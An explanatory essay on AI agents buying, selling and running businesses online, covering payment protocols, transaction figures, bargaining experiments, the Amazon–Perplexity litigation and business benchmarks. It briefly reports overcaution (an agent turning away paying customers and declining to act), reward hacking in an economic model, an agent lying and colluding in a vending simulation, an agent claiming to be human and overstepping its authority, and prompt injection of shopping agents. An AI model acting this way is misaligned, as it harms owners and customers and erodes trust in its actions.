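# AI agents as economic actors online, and the people hired to work for them

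## What the claim says and where it comes from

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions over many steps, such as writing messages, using websites and spending money. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that types, clicks and scrolls in a web browser much as a person does. Until then economists had mostly studied AI as a tool that firms add to production. Some then began to ask what happens when the software itself buys and sells.

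The boldest version of the claim is that AI agents could come to make most transactions and control most capital in online services, and would hire people for whatever they cannot do themselves. This wording conflates at least three different futures, and telling them apart requires distinguishing between controlling money and owning it.

### Control and ownership

Suppose the owner of a small web shop gives an agent $1,000 and tells it to sell phone cases. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, quote a larger version of this instruction from the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, which is to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months from a $100,000 investment. The shop owner is the agent's principal, the person or company on whose behalf it acts. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity*, use the word for any consumer or business that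 deploys an agent. A customer who sends her own agent to look for phone cases is also a principal, and the two agents may haggle with each other.

In its first month the agent spends $600 on stock and $100 on hosting and model fees, and sells everything for $900. The remaining $200 belongs to the owner, and the agent owns nothing. The owner has what economists call the residual claim, the right to whatever income is left after a business has paid everyone else. This right is most of what it means to own the shop. Control is the power to decide how to use the money. If the agent chooses the supplier, the stock and the price, it has control. It is also the shop's economic actor, the one who makes the decisions to buy, sell, hire or invest, whether or not they own the money.

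This split is familiar. Hired managers run shops for absent owners, and fund managers invest other people's savings. The old worry is that the manager may want something the owner does not, and Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, builds an economic model of that worry for AI. In the model a firm's owner delegates computing capacity, A, to an agent, which diverts some part of it, b, to a task nobody authorised, such as passing a performance test without doing the work behind it. The agent chooses b to make this sum as large as possible:

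J = m × Π(A − b) + f(b)

Here Π is the firm's profit from the capacity left for useful work, m is the share of that profit people can expect to keep, given the risk of an economy-wide loss, and f(b) is the score the agent gets from the unauthorised task. The agent diverts capacity until one more unit would reduce expected profit by as much as it raised the score. The owner knows all this and keeps formal authority, but cannot enforce how the agent uses the capacity or reverse an allocation once the agent has made it. In the phone-case shop, an agent that values customer ratings might give away stock to collect five-star reviews. The owner would still have a right to all the profit, but the profit would be smaller. Pinter assumes an agent with these preferences rather than measuring one, so the model shows how control can matter without ownership, but not how often it does.

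### Three readings

In the weak reading, agents make most online transactions on behalf of human principals. A shop owner, for example, decides what to sell and for how much, and the agent finds the supplier and sends the order. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to arrive in roughly this form. They point out that people don't value an agent's work, such as compiling gas grill prices, for its own sake, but will use an agent if it gets them a better grill or saves them effort. They foresee three stages: agents first take over separate tasks while decision rights stay where they were, then do the routine steps while people keep to judgment and oversight, and finally processes are rebuilt around what agents can do.

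In the middle reading, agents also decide how most online capital is used, while people are still entitled to what is left after costs and debts are paid. For example, the shop's agent switches from selling phone cases to selling headphones because the margins are better, and it puts half the profit into advertising. The owner learns of both decisions from the monthly statement.

In the strong reading agents hold the assets and answer to no owner. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe how software might get there in four levels:

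- At Level 1 a human sponsor supplies the accounts and the computing, and can end the agent by cancelling them.
- At Level 2 the agent controls its own funds and breaks even: its expected revenue covers model use, outside tools, servers, transaction fees and the waste from failed attempts. One hosting company can still switch it off.
- At Level 3 it rents new servers and copies itself onto them faster than anyone takes the copies down.
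- At Level 4 it also revises its own strategies and code when conditions change.

A phone-case shop at Level 4 would keep trading after its owner lost interest or died. Qu and colleagues add that such agents could hire people through the marketplace RentAHuman, and would then act as "capital owners" profiting from human labour. According to *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), workers on RentAHuman cannot tell whether a person or a program is employing them.

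The strong reading is in places closer to the middle one than the language suggests. The agents that Qu and colleagues analyse still pursue a goal that a developer gave them, such as steady revenue. The paper describes three ways to handle the money: all copies of an agent share one wallet with the developer, each copy has its own wallet and passes surplus to the developer as a kind of tax, or each copy keeps everything. Qu and colleagues expect the arrangements that pay the developer to come first, because developers profit from them. But an agent that sends its surplus to a person fits the middle reading, however hard it is to shut down, so only the third arrangement fits the strong one.

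Qu and colleagues also concede that evidence of agents supporting themselves for long is limited. They cite the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, on which the best agent in 2025 did acceptable work on 2.5 percent of the projects. That number is out of date, as *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports 41.3 percent. Still, a freelance project comes with a client and a brief, and finishing one is much easier than finding the next client and staying solvent for a year.

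### What "main economic actor" could mean

In a different month, the shop's agent buys 5,000 price look-ups from a data service at a tenth of a cent each, and the owner places one $600 order for stock. The agent makes 5,000 of the 5,001 purchases but spends $5 of the $605 total, less than 1 percent. It owns none of the assets.

Decisions are the hardest thing to count. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), a study of linked digital markets in which agents trade with one another, notes that AI systems can make thousands of decisions in an instant, too fast for people to oversee as they happen. If every decision counts equally, software makes more of them than people do almost from the first day, but that result means little because changing a price by one cent counts as much as closing the shop. Weighting decisions by importance raises another problem. If the agent found the supplier, compared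 the offers and drew up the $600 order, and the owner clicked "approve" without reading it, it is hard to say who decided.

Most of the figures in circulation support only the weaker versions of the claim. Takshashila Institution's *The Coming Era of Autonomous Economies* (2026) cites a reported total of more than 165 million transactions by April 2026 on x402, a protocol for payments between programs. The total doesn't show how much money changed hands, and ordinary scripts with no AI model behind them can make these payments too. The same article cites Adobe's finding that traffic from generative AI sources to US retail sites grew 4,700 percent in the year to July 2025. That figure measures growth in visits and doesn't show how many led to purchases or whether an agent decided on any of those purchases.

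So the weak reading could come true by transaction count even if agents' share of spending barely changed. The middle reading has to be measured by how much money agents direct, whoever owns it. The strong reading can only be measured by the assets agents hold that don't ultimately belong to a person.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Software was paying people for small jobs long before it could hold a conversation. Amazon announced Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for such jobs, on November 2, 2005. *Amazon’s Mechanical Turk*, a post on the blog of Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, described the rush of interest in the marketplace's first three weeks. The name comes from an eighteenth-century chess "automaton" with a human player hidden inside. Amazon had millions of small tasks that computers did badly, such as choosing the best street photograph of a business or telling whether the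 text on a scanned Japanese page ran vertically or horizontally.

Jeff Barr and Luis Felipe Cabrera of Amazon explained in ACM Queue in 2006 how Mechanical Turk worked. A requester, the person or company with work to be done, deposited the workers' pay in advance plus a 10 percent fee for Amazon. The requester's program then uploaded the tasks, priced at one cent or more each. Workers chose tasks on the website and sent in answers, and the program retrieved and approved them, which released the money. To guard against careless work, the program could send the same question to five people and accept an answer that three of them agreed on. Nobody on the requester's side had to look at the answers, but a developer had decided beforehand what to ask and what to pay. Software placed the transactions and people kept control, so the service already fit the weak reading in 2006. It reportedly connected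 more than 500,000 workers at its peak, according to TechRadar's *AWS is shutting down Mechanical Turk*. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026) give September 30, 2026 as the day it closed permanently.

The idea of putting software in charge of the business itself came from cryptocurrency. Enthusiasts were publicly discussing "decentralized autonomous corporations" by 2013, according to *Decentralized Autonomous Organization*, a glossary entry in the journal *Internet Policy Review*. In *DAOs, DACs, DAs and More*, Vitalik Buterin (2014), a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, described the decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, as an entity that exists on the internet, has its own capital, and hires people for the tasks it cannot do. He summarised this as "automation at the center, humans at the edges". The corporate variant pays dividends to shareholders, so people have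 a claim on the profits left after expenses. Buterin distinguished both from a fully autonomous agent, which needs no particular human. His example was a cloud service that runs a business on one rented server and spends its profits on renting more. Qu and colleagues' Level 3 is much the same kind of agent, but with a language model as part of it.

Buterin also saw the difficulty about decisions, writing that there is no real difference between making a decision and controlling all the information that goes into it. He resolved it by asking what the participants regard as legitimate. If members conspire to steer the organisation, that is normal politics where humans are in charge but a malfunction where the software is. Bitcoin failed this test at least once, in 2013, when a software mismatch split its ledger in two and the operators of the big mining pools agreed in a chat room which version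 should survive. Later organisations of this type have relied on votes by the holders of their tokens. Buterin now calls that design inefficient and open to capture, as The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting* (2026) reports. By the 2014 definitions, an organisation that its members steer by voting has humans at the centre.

*Ghost Work* (Gray and Suri, 2019) examines the paid human labour that apps and websites conceal behind apparently automatic services, which it calls ghost work. According to a review in Jotwell, the research took five years and included more than 200 interviews. Gray and Suri ask readers to imagine an Uber driver who has shaved off his beard. His morning selfie no longer matches the photograph on file, so the software flags his account. A woman in Hyderabad then has a limited time to compare the two pictures. If her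 answer passes a preset check, the software pays her within minutes. If it fails, she gets nothing and has no real way to complain. Gray and Suri estimate that about one in every 100 Uber pickups in the United States involves such a comparison, or roughly 13,000 a day.

In a practical sense this woman already works for a program. But Uber wrote the rules and kept the profit, so software hiring people is, by itself, poor evidence for the middle or the strong reading. AI agents might go further by working out for themselves which job they need a person to do. ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* describes a 2023 test in which GPT-4 enlisted a gig worker for a small online chore, though a researcher operated the browser for it and gave it a hint.

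### What would have to hold

The full claim depends on five conditions. An agent has to be able to pay, which requires sellers and payment systems that accept orders from software. It has to earn enough from sales to cover stock, hosting and model fees without more money from the owner. It has to be able to hire people, because it will eventually need someone to inspect a damaged shipment or visit a warehouse. Its deals have to be legally enforceable. Otherwise a supplier could keep the $600 and send nothing, and a supplier the agent had cheated would have nobody to sue. Finally, its capital has to grow, because shops with $1,000 each will not add up to most online capital unless agents reinvest what they earn or owners keep giving them more.

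The weak reading requires little beyond the first link and principals who are willing to delegate. The middle reading requires agents that earn well enough for owners to trust them with large sums, but the agents can rely on the legal standing of their owners, whose names are on the contracts. Under the strong reading, agents have no owners, so they would need some other legal standing. Hadfield and Koh describe one legal route that would tie every agent to an accountable person and another that would grant agents legal personality, with assets in their own name that a court could seize. Only the second would allow a lawful business that nobody owns.

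## How agents pay, buy and negotiate online

Being able to pay, the first of those conditions, involves several steps before any money moves. Suppose the owner of the phone-case shop tells the agent to buy 200 cases for at most $600. That instruction gives the agent its authority and its spending limit. The limit is safer in the payment system than in the agent's instructions, because a bank can refuse a $700 payment even if the agent has misread them. The agent looks for suppliers, and may pay a data service to look up what such cases usually cost. It asks several suppliers for quotes, haggles, and agrees on $580 with one of them. The supplier wants proof that a real customer approved the order. Then the agent pays. If only 150 cases arrive, someone has to complain and get a partial refund.

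In mass-market products, people still do part of the buying themselves. In November 2026 OpenAI began letting American online shops run Business Agents inside ChatGPT that answer customers' questions using the shop's own product data. According to *OpenAI lets businesses claim ChatGPT profiles and launch their own agents* (Constantin, 2026), customers must explicitly approve each purchase and, for now, buy on the shop's own website. OpenAI is working with Visa to let agents make payments.

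### What each way of paying proves

Card networks have a head start because sellers already take their cards. In 2025 Visa and Mastercard each introduced a scheme in which an agent pays with a token, a stand-in for the card number that the network can tie to that agent. Under Visa's scheme the agent also signs its requests with a cryptographic key, so the seller can tell that a recognised agent is acting for a real cardholder. If goods are missing, the agent's owner can ask the bank to reverse the charge, as with any card purchase. But the token doesn't show whether the owner wanted those goods at that price. Cards are also poorly suited to tiny payments, since the seller usually pays a fixed fee of several cents plus a percentage of the sale.

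Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, is meant to record what the owner wanted. The owner signs a mandate, a tamper-evident digital statement of what the agent may buy. Owners who are at the screen sign the final basket, while those who are away sign conditions beforehand, such as 200 cases for at most $600, and the agent may order once it finds an offer that meets them. The supplier and the bank can later check the order against the mandate, which helps if the owner denies authorising it. In April 2026, Google gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets log-in standards, according to the security firm OpenZeppelin (2026).

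A signature can't protect the agent from deception, though. A supplier could use a form of prompt injection, hiding text on its web page that tells visiting agents the worst cases are the only ones in stock. Splunk's *The Agent Economy* points out that this attacks the decision rather than the payment, so a mandate can have a valid signature and still not match what the owner meant.

OpenAI and Stripe, a payments company, published the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which covers checkout, in the same month as AP2. The agent sends the basket to the seller in a standard format, and the seller returns a total with tax and delivery. Once the buyer confirms, the agent passes on a payment token that works only for that seller and up to that amount, so a stolen token would be of little use. The seller still charges the customer, ships the goods and handles returns. The protocol works only with sellers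 who have built the interface.

None of this suits a price look-up that costs a tenth of a cent. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, built the x402 protocol for payments of that kind, and *When Machines Pay Machines* sets out the steps:

1. The agent asks the data service for a price.
2. The server answers with the web's status code 402, "Payment Required", and a charge of $0.001.
3. The agent signs a payment, typically in stablecoins (digital tokens pegged to the dollar), and gets back proof that it paid.
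4. The agent repeats the request with the proof attached, and the server sends the data.

The agent needs no card and no account with the service. The owner can cap the spending by putting only $20 in the agent's wallet. The proof shows that a wallet paid, but not who or what controls it. The buyer also can't reverse the payment if the data turn out to be wrong, which hardly matters for a tenth of a cent but would matter a great deal for $580. OpenZeppelin mentions an emerging standard, ERC-8183, that would add escrow, so that the seller gets the money only once someone has judged the work and accepted it.

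Splunk's article argues that these protocols complement each other more than they compete. For example, the shop's agent could pay for its look-ups through x402 and for its stock with a card, under a signed mandate.

### How much money is moving

Anyone can count stablecoin payments on public blockchains, but the raw counts are very misleading. Forkast's *The x402 Foundation Activated a 27-Year-Old Internet Code* (2026) reports over 200 million x402 transactions by June 2026. Many are wash trades, in which someone makes a service look busy by paying themselves or sending money round in a circle. Artemis Analytics, a blockchain data firm, built a filter to catch them. The filter flagged an average of 64 percent of transactions between November 2025 and February 2026, and 90 percent on the worst day, according to Four Pillars' *x402 on Polygon*. Forkast cites another Artemis finding, that more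 than 95 percent of the activity was signalling between programs and involved no exchange between a buyer and a seller. The share evidently depends on the period and on what counts as a real purchase. Artemis keeps the details of its filter secret to prevent evasion, so outsiders can't check it.

*AI agents are starting to buy things. But how much?* compares three totals for agent payments over the same 30 days: $24 million reported, $3 million visible on the blockchain, and $1.6 million after removing wash trades. In July 2026, OpenZeppelin was still giving the uncorrected $24 million total for "a recent 30-day period".

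Visa and Artemis later published figures for a longer period. Vaughn (2026), in *Visa/Artemis*, gives 109.6 million x402 transactions averaging $0.14, or about $15 million in total. Visa's *Agentic Payments* dates the data to April 21, 2026, about eleven months after x402 launched, and explains that its totals exclude the wash trades and tests that analysts could identify. Another Forkast article puts real volume at $28,000 to $40,000 a day. Converted to daily amounts, all of these estimates fall between about $28,000 and $53,000, partly because most of them rely on Artemis. Heretic Research compares the lowest figure with global online sales of $6.88 trillion a year, or about $19 billion a day. Even the highest estimate is less than $3 for every $1 million of those sales.

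What the money buys has changed several times, according to TRM Labs' *Who's Actually Paying?*, which sorts the merchants it could identify on Base, Coinbase's blockchain. In late 2025 the volume was mostly speculation, much of it apparently people minting meme tokens, plus a burst of payments to a single AI service. One payment contract then dominated the first half of 2026, and AI services began to return in the middle of the year. The average payment is still tiny, at $0.11 on x402 and $0.09 on a rival protocol from Stripe and the blockchain Tempo, according to Crypto News Navigator's *Agentic payments surge to the highest level in 3 months*. But the article also cites an estimate from the analytics firm Chainalysis that payments of $1 or more now make up 95 percent of the value, up from 49 percent in early 2025, which would mean that a small number of larger payments account for nearly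 all the money.

None of these figures includes what agents buy with ordinary cards. These purchases are much harder to count, because a shop may not be able to tell an agent working in a customer's own browser from the customer. So the blockchain data show that programs spend little through one new channel, but not how large agents' share of online sales could be.

### Cheaper deals and new costs

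The case for expecting much more rests on Ronald Coase's 1937 argument that using a market has its own costs, including those of learning prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps them. Firms exist partly because it is often cheaper to do work in-house than to pay those costs. Shahidi and colleagues argue that agents could do these tasks at very little cost. An agent can ask for many quotes at once. It can also outlast a person in a negotiation, because delay uses only computing time. Shahidi and colleagues imagine agents starting to haggle in January 2026 over rentals for summer 2027. After a deal is made, the agent can keep checking that the supplier delivers.

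Cheaper contracting would also change which work a business does itself. The shop's agent might pay a specialist agent to write product descriptions, much as a small firm hires a copywriter. In June 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange OKX opened OKX AI, a marketplace where agents find, hire and pay other agents in stablecoins. *Crypto Exchange unveils marketplace where AI agents can hire each other* (Ramesh, 2026) reports that the launch followed a private trial with fifty early service providers. OKX's marketing chief expects commerce by autonomous agents to become a trillion-dollar market within five years. That is optimistic, given that x402 takes in perhaps $50,000 on a good day.

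An agent can save its principal money only if it has enough information about the principal's preferences. Shahidi and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who do paid online tasks wrote down their preferences. One liked games and puzzles, and refused any task that took over 30 minutes, paid under $10 an hour or required an audio recording. A language model could easily rank the available tasks from this, and could reasonably infer that the same person would dislike recording video. Restocking phone cases involves very few preferences, while buying a house involves far more, many of which the buyer has never put into words. Shahidi and colleagues therefore expect adoption of agents to depend on how many preferences a purchase involves.

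They also foresee new costs, most obviously from congestion. If 10,000 shops' agents each ask 50 suppliers for a quote and each buys from one, 490,000 of the 500,000 requests lead nowhere, and the suppliers pay to answer all of them. Something similar is already happening in hiring. Tailoring a job application with AI takes almost no effort, and many firms now report receiving several times as many applications as before. One remedy is to charge for requests. Cloudflare, which manages traffic for websites, lets its customers charge automated programs for reading their pages. A small fee for one request would matter little to an agent that intends to buy, but sending another 49 that lead nowhere would become expensive.

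The problems caused by hidden identity are harder to solve with prices. One person could run a thousand agents that pose as new customers, each claiming the first-order discount. Shahidi and colleagues discuss proof-of-personhood schemes, such as one that scans irises to check that each user is a different person, but these work only if very many people sign up. Anonymity also has legitimate uses. Disney bought the land for Walt Disney World anonymously so that the owners wouldn't raise their prices, and an agent could do the same for a small buyer.

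It is also unclear who would keep the savings. Price differences between sellers persisted after the internet arrived, partly because sellers found ways to make their offers hard to compare. Many economists had expected these differences to disappear. Shahidi and colleagues think the differences may also persist when agents do the shopping. Agents would cut prices most where firms profit from customers' mistakes, such as choosing phone contracts that don't fit how much they call.

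### Agents bargaining with each other

In December 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had AI agents bargain with each other over real goods (*Project Deal*, 2026). It recruited 69 of its San Francisco employees and gave each a $100 budget. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how their agent should negotiate. The agents then posted offers and haggled in Slack, the company's chat system, with no standard procedure. No human could step in or approve a deal.

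Anthropic ran this market four times in parallel. In two runs every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. Only the deals from one all-Opus run counted, and the employees didn't know which run it was until they had answered a survey. More than 500 items were on offer in that run, and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including one that got an employee the same model of snowboard he already owned. The employees then met and swapped the goods.

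The stronger model, Opus, got better terms than Haiku. In the mixed runs, people with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. Anthropic also compared prices for 161 items that sold in at least two of the four runs. On average, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are sizable relative to the median price of $12. The same buyer paid $38 for a broken folding bicycle when Haiku was selling it and $65 when Opus was. Sellers who told their agents to bargain hard set higher asking prices, and once Anthropic accounted for that, the instruction had no detectable effect on prices.

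The people with the weaker agent, Haiku, mostly didn't notice. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 is even-handed, and people with Opus gave 4.05. Of the 28 employees who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's when they compared the two. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. An owner who judged an agent by how its deals felt could therefore keep losing money without knowing it.

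This was a single market among colleagues, in which the employer supplied the money and nobody tried to cheat. Both models are now well behind the best ones, but the gap between them matters more here, and customers will presumably always differ in how good an agent they can afford.

In *Magentic Marketplace*, a Microsoft simulation (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), agents for 100 customers bought restaurant meals and home improvements from agents for 300 businesses. When the search tool returned the right candidates, the best models came close to the best possible outcome for customers, but they did much worse as the market grew. Every model also strongly favoured the first offer to arrive, so answering quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of offering better quality. Some models were easily manipulated into sending all their payments to malicious sellers.

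The preference for first offers complicates the argument about search costs. An agent that could compare fifty quotes but takes the first one saves its owner time but no money, and suppliers would learn to compete on speed. The finding comes from 2025 models and made-up customers, so newer agents may well do better. Still, it suggests that easy search will not lead to thorough comparison unless developers train and test for it.

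### How platforms can shut agents out

Agents can do all of this only if the seller gives them access. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that customers bring themselves from "bowling-shoe" agents, which the platform lends out as a bowling alley lends shoes. A customer's own agent can compare prices across sites, while the platform's agent has better data about that platform but may steer the customer toward whatever benefits the platform.

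Amazon has strong reasons to prefer its own shopping agents to outside ones. It earned roughly $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*, and its shopping assistant Rufus brought in nearly $12 billion in additional annualised sales. Amazon has blocked dozens of outside agents, including ChatGPT. Perplexity, an AI search company whose Comet browser includes a shopping assistant, told the court that "AI agents don't have eyeballs" to see Amazon's advertising.

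Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was shopping for a customer and for refusing to stop. A district judge granted an injunction in March 2026. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put it on hold before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). The court threw out the injunction on August 4.

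The ruling depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers under the federal anti-hacking law. Comet runs on the customer's machine. When a customer asks for a product, the assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the judges reasoned that the customer accessed the site, because Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's and the assistant was a tool, not a person. The judges also worried that a ruling for Amazon could expose ordinary customers to criminal charges for helping Perplexity get in.

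The decision stops Amazon from using hacking law against agents like Perplexity's, but it doesn't oblige Amazon to serve them. An agent that ran its browser on the developer's servers would contact Amazon directly and might lose the same case. Rijo (2026) notes in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the judges left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, and that Amazon can still set rules through its terms of service.

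Amazon asked the appeals court to reconsider and lost again on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Later that month it blocked Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta declined a request to leave Amazon out of it. Muse users who tried to shop on Amazon saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was breaking terms the users had agreed to. Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' log-in details. Meta said at launch that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods.

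On September 21 Amazon also filed an amended complaint, based on contract law, against Perplexity. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what its own servers did. The accusation could matter a good deal, because the August ruling depended on the servers' behavior. If Amazon wins on contract grounds, any large platform could keep outside agents away by banning them in its terms of service. The phone-case shop's agent could then buy from such a platform only with its permission or by leaving the order to the platform's own assistant.

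## Whether agents can run a business at a profit

An agent that can reach sellers and pay them still has to earn back what it spends. The phone-case shop made $200 in its first month after paying $100 for hosting and model fees. If those fees had been $350, the shop would have lost $50 with the same customers. An agent runs up model fees every time it reads an email or works out a price, even on days when nobody buys anything. Some of the best-known tests leave these fees out, so their results look better than an owner's accounts would.

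Most of the evidence comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that puts AI models in charge of simulated and real businesses. Agents do well in the simulations and badly in the real businesses, mostly because the real ones have to find customers.

### Simulated businesses

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine's spot on the street. It looks for suppliers online, orders by email, moves goods from storage to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try a bait-and-switch, others deliver late or go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The model gets no help, and the run ends early if it fails to pay the daily fee for more than ten days in a row.

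The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 and Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937. A trend line through the scores of successive record holders rises by $822 a month. According to Andon Labs, the top models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and get good prices by haggling or finding better suppliers.

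The balance doesn't include the cost of running the model, which Andon Labs charts separately. A run produces 60 to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. At an illustrative price of $10 per million, the output alone would cost $600 to $1,000. Astra's gains would easily cover this, but a model that only doubled its $500 would have lost money.

High scores can also come from behaviour that a real owner would be held responsible for. Claude Opus 5 took the lead in July 2026 by lying and colluding, according to a TechCrunch item that LampLighter (2026) reposted in *AI Got Downright Ruthless When Told to Run a Vending Machine*.

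Princeton University's CEO-Bench, released in June 2026, is a harder simulation. The model gets $1 million and runs a subscription startup for 500 simulated days, with 34 tools for tasks such as pricing, product development and customer support. It can't see what each of the 26 customer groups will pay or how much each cares about quality, so it has to infer this from subscriptions, cancellations, complaints and social media. 金融界's *AI老板500天模拟经营* (2026) reports that most models failed to keep the initial $1 million. Claude Fable 5, the exception, survived both of its runs. The better run ended with $47.1 million in cash and cost $386 in model fees.

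These impressive results suggest that a good model can keep a complicated business in order for a long time. But the designers of a simulation decide in advance that customers exist and will buy the right product at the right price, whereas a real shop may stock nothing that customers would buy at any price.

### A shop with customers next door

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) replaced the simulated machine with a real one. Anthropic and Andon Labs set up a small shop in the lunchroom of Anthropic's San Francisco office, run by a version of Claude named Claudius. In the first phase, described in June 2025, Claudius used Claude Sonnet 3.7 and worked alone. It lost money over time. Employees talked it into selling products, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

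For the second phase, reported in December 2025, Anthropic changed almost everything at once. Claudius moved to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It got software to track customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and an inventory system that always showed what it had paid for each item. It could also send payment links, so customers paid before it ordered anything. It still couldn't pay suppliers itself, and had to check with a human before every purchase.

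Anthropic says one of the most effective changes was a simple procedure that required Claudius to look up prices and delivery times before answering a request. In the first phase, it would reply with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. After the change, prices were higher and waits were longer, but both were more realistic.

The company also gave Claudius a manager, another Claude agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which gave up the whole price of an item rather than part of it, as a discount would. Anthropic thinks the shop may have made money in spite of its manager. Both agents ran on the same model and had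 many of the same blind spots. A third agent, which designed and ordered T-shirts and other merchandise, helped more, probably because its job was clearly separate.

By the end of the second phase, the business rarely had a week with a loss, and it had grown to two machines in San Francisco, one in New York and one in London. It was still very small. Partway through one quarter, Cash counted $2,649 in revenue toward a target of $15,000. Anthropic doesn't mention subtracting the cost of running the models. It's also impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from the new tools and procedures.

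People did a lot of the work, including delivering goods, stacking shelves and rescuing the agents from bad deals. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire them as a security officer, though it had no authority to hire anyone and the $10 an hour it offered was well below California's minimum wage.

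Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters try both versions of the setup. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its whole inventory, and the machine went bankrupt. Anthropic suspects that many of the problems arise because models are trained to be helpful and so treat customers the way a friend would.

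Project Vend shows an agent trading at a profit under favourable conditions. The customers worked in the same building and told the agent, Claudius, what they wanted, so it never had to pay to reach strangers or guess what they would buy.

### Fifteen online businesses

Andon Labs' MMM-Bench (*Make Me a Million-Bench*) tested whether AI agents can run a business at a profit. Starting on November 30, 2026, three of the strongest models available each invented and ran five real online businesses, and after 77 hours all 15 had lost money. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business had $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, card payments through Stripe, web hosting, a browser and email, and its agent could start further agents to help. The rules banned unsolicited messages to potential customers and required the agents to offer easy refunds, deliver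 within 24 hours and sell something that a customer couldn't get just by asking a chatbot.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Total loss | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $447 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $1,013 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $1,282 | $256 |
| All three | 12 | $826 | $2,742 | $183 |

Astra came first because the ranking goes by profit and Astra spent the least. An agent that left all $5,000 in the bank would have ranked above every model in the table. Astra's advertising came to just $65 for each business. It wouldn't agree to websites' terms of service for the companies it ran, and it read the 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. Andon Labs says Astra concluded that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) adds that Astra based this conclusion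 more on pessimism than on data.

Claude's results are more informative because it made sales. Its business Same Day Funeral Programs, which offers same-day printing of funeral programs, made two sales for a total of $338 and lost $503. It therefore spent about $840, or $420 for each sale of about $170. Rescheck Desk, which prepares energy-code reports that builders need for permits, came closer to breaking even. It sold four reports for $316 and lost $134, so it spent about $112 for each $79 sale.

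Both found something strangers would pay for but spent too much to reach them. All 12 sales in the test came through Google Ads. Claude turned 1.7 percent of clicks into purchases, while businesses run by people typically manage about 4 percent. At 4 percent, the same clicks would have brought Claude's five businesses about $1,640 in sales. Their costs were about $1,710, so they would have nearly broken even if filling the extra orders had cost nothing.

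Few businesses make a profit in their first three days, and a person would need time to learn which advertisements work. The test had no human competitors, and the weeks before Christmas probably favoured some products over others. But these losses don't include the cost of the models, which would make them larger.

A smaller experiment suggests how much running the models can cost. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each got $300, a computer and instructions to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. They earned nothing and spent about $360 on real purchases and $2,800 on model use ($400 per agent). If the agents in MMM-Bench cost a similar amount to run, their model fees were larger than the losses in the table.

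In an earlier experiment, *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, Bottleneck Labs gave GPT-5.6 Sol an existing iPhone app with 61 users, $350 in working capital and unlimited model use. The agent improved the app's code, then spent most of its 24 hours looking for a way to reach customers. It gained five users and no revenue. The cash balance fell by $99.50, but Bottleneck Labs puts the total loss at $447, presumably because it counts the model fees.

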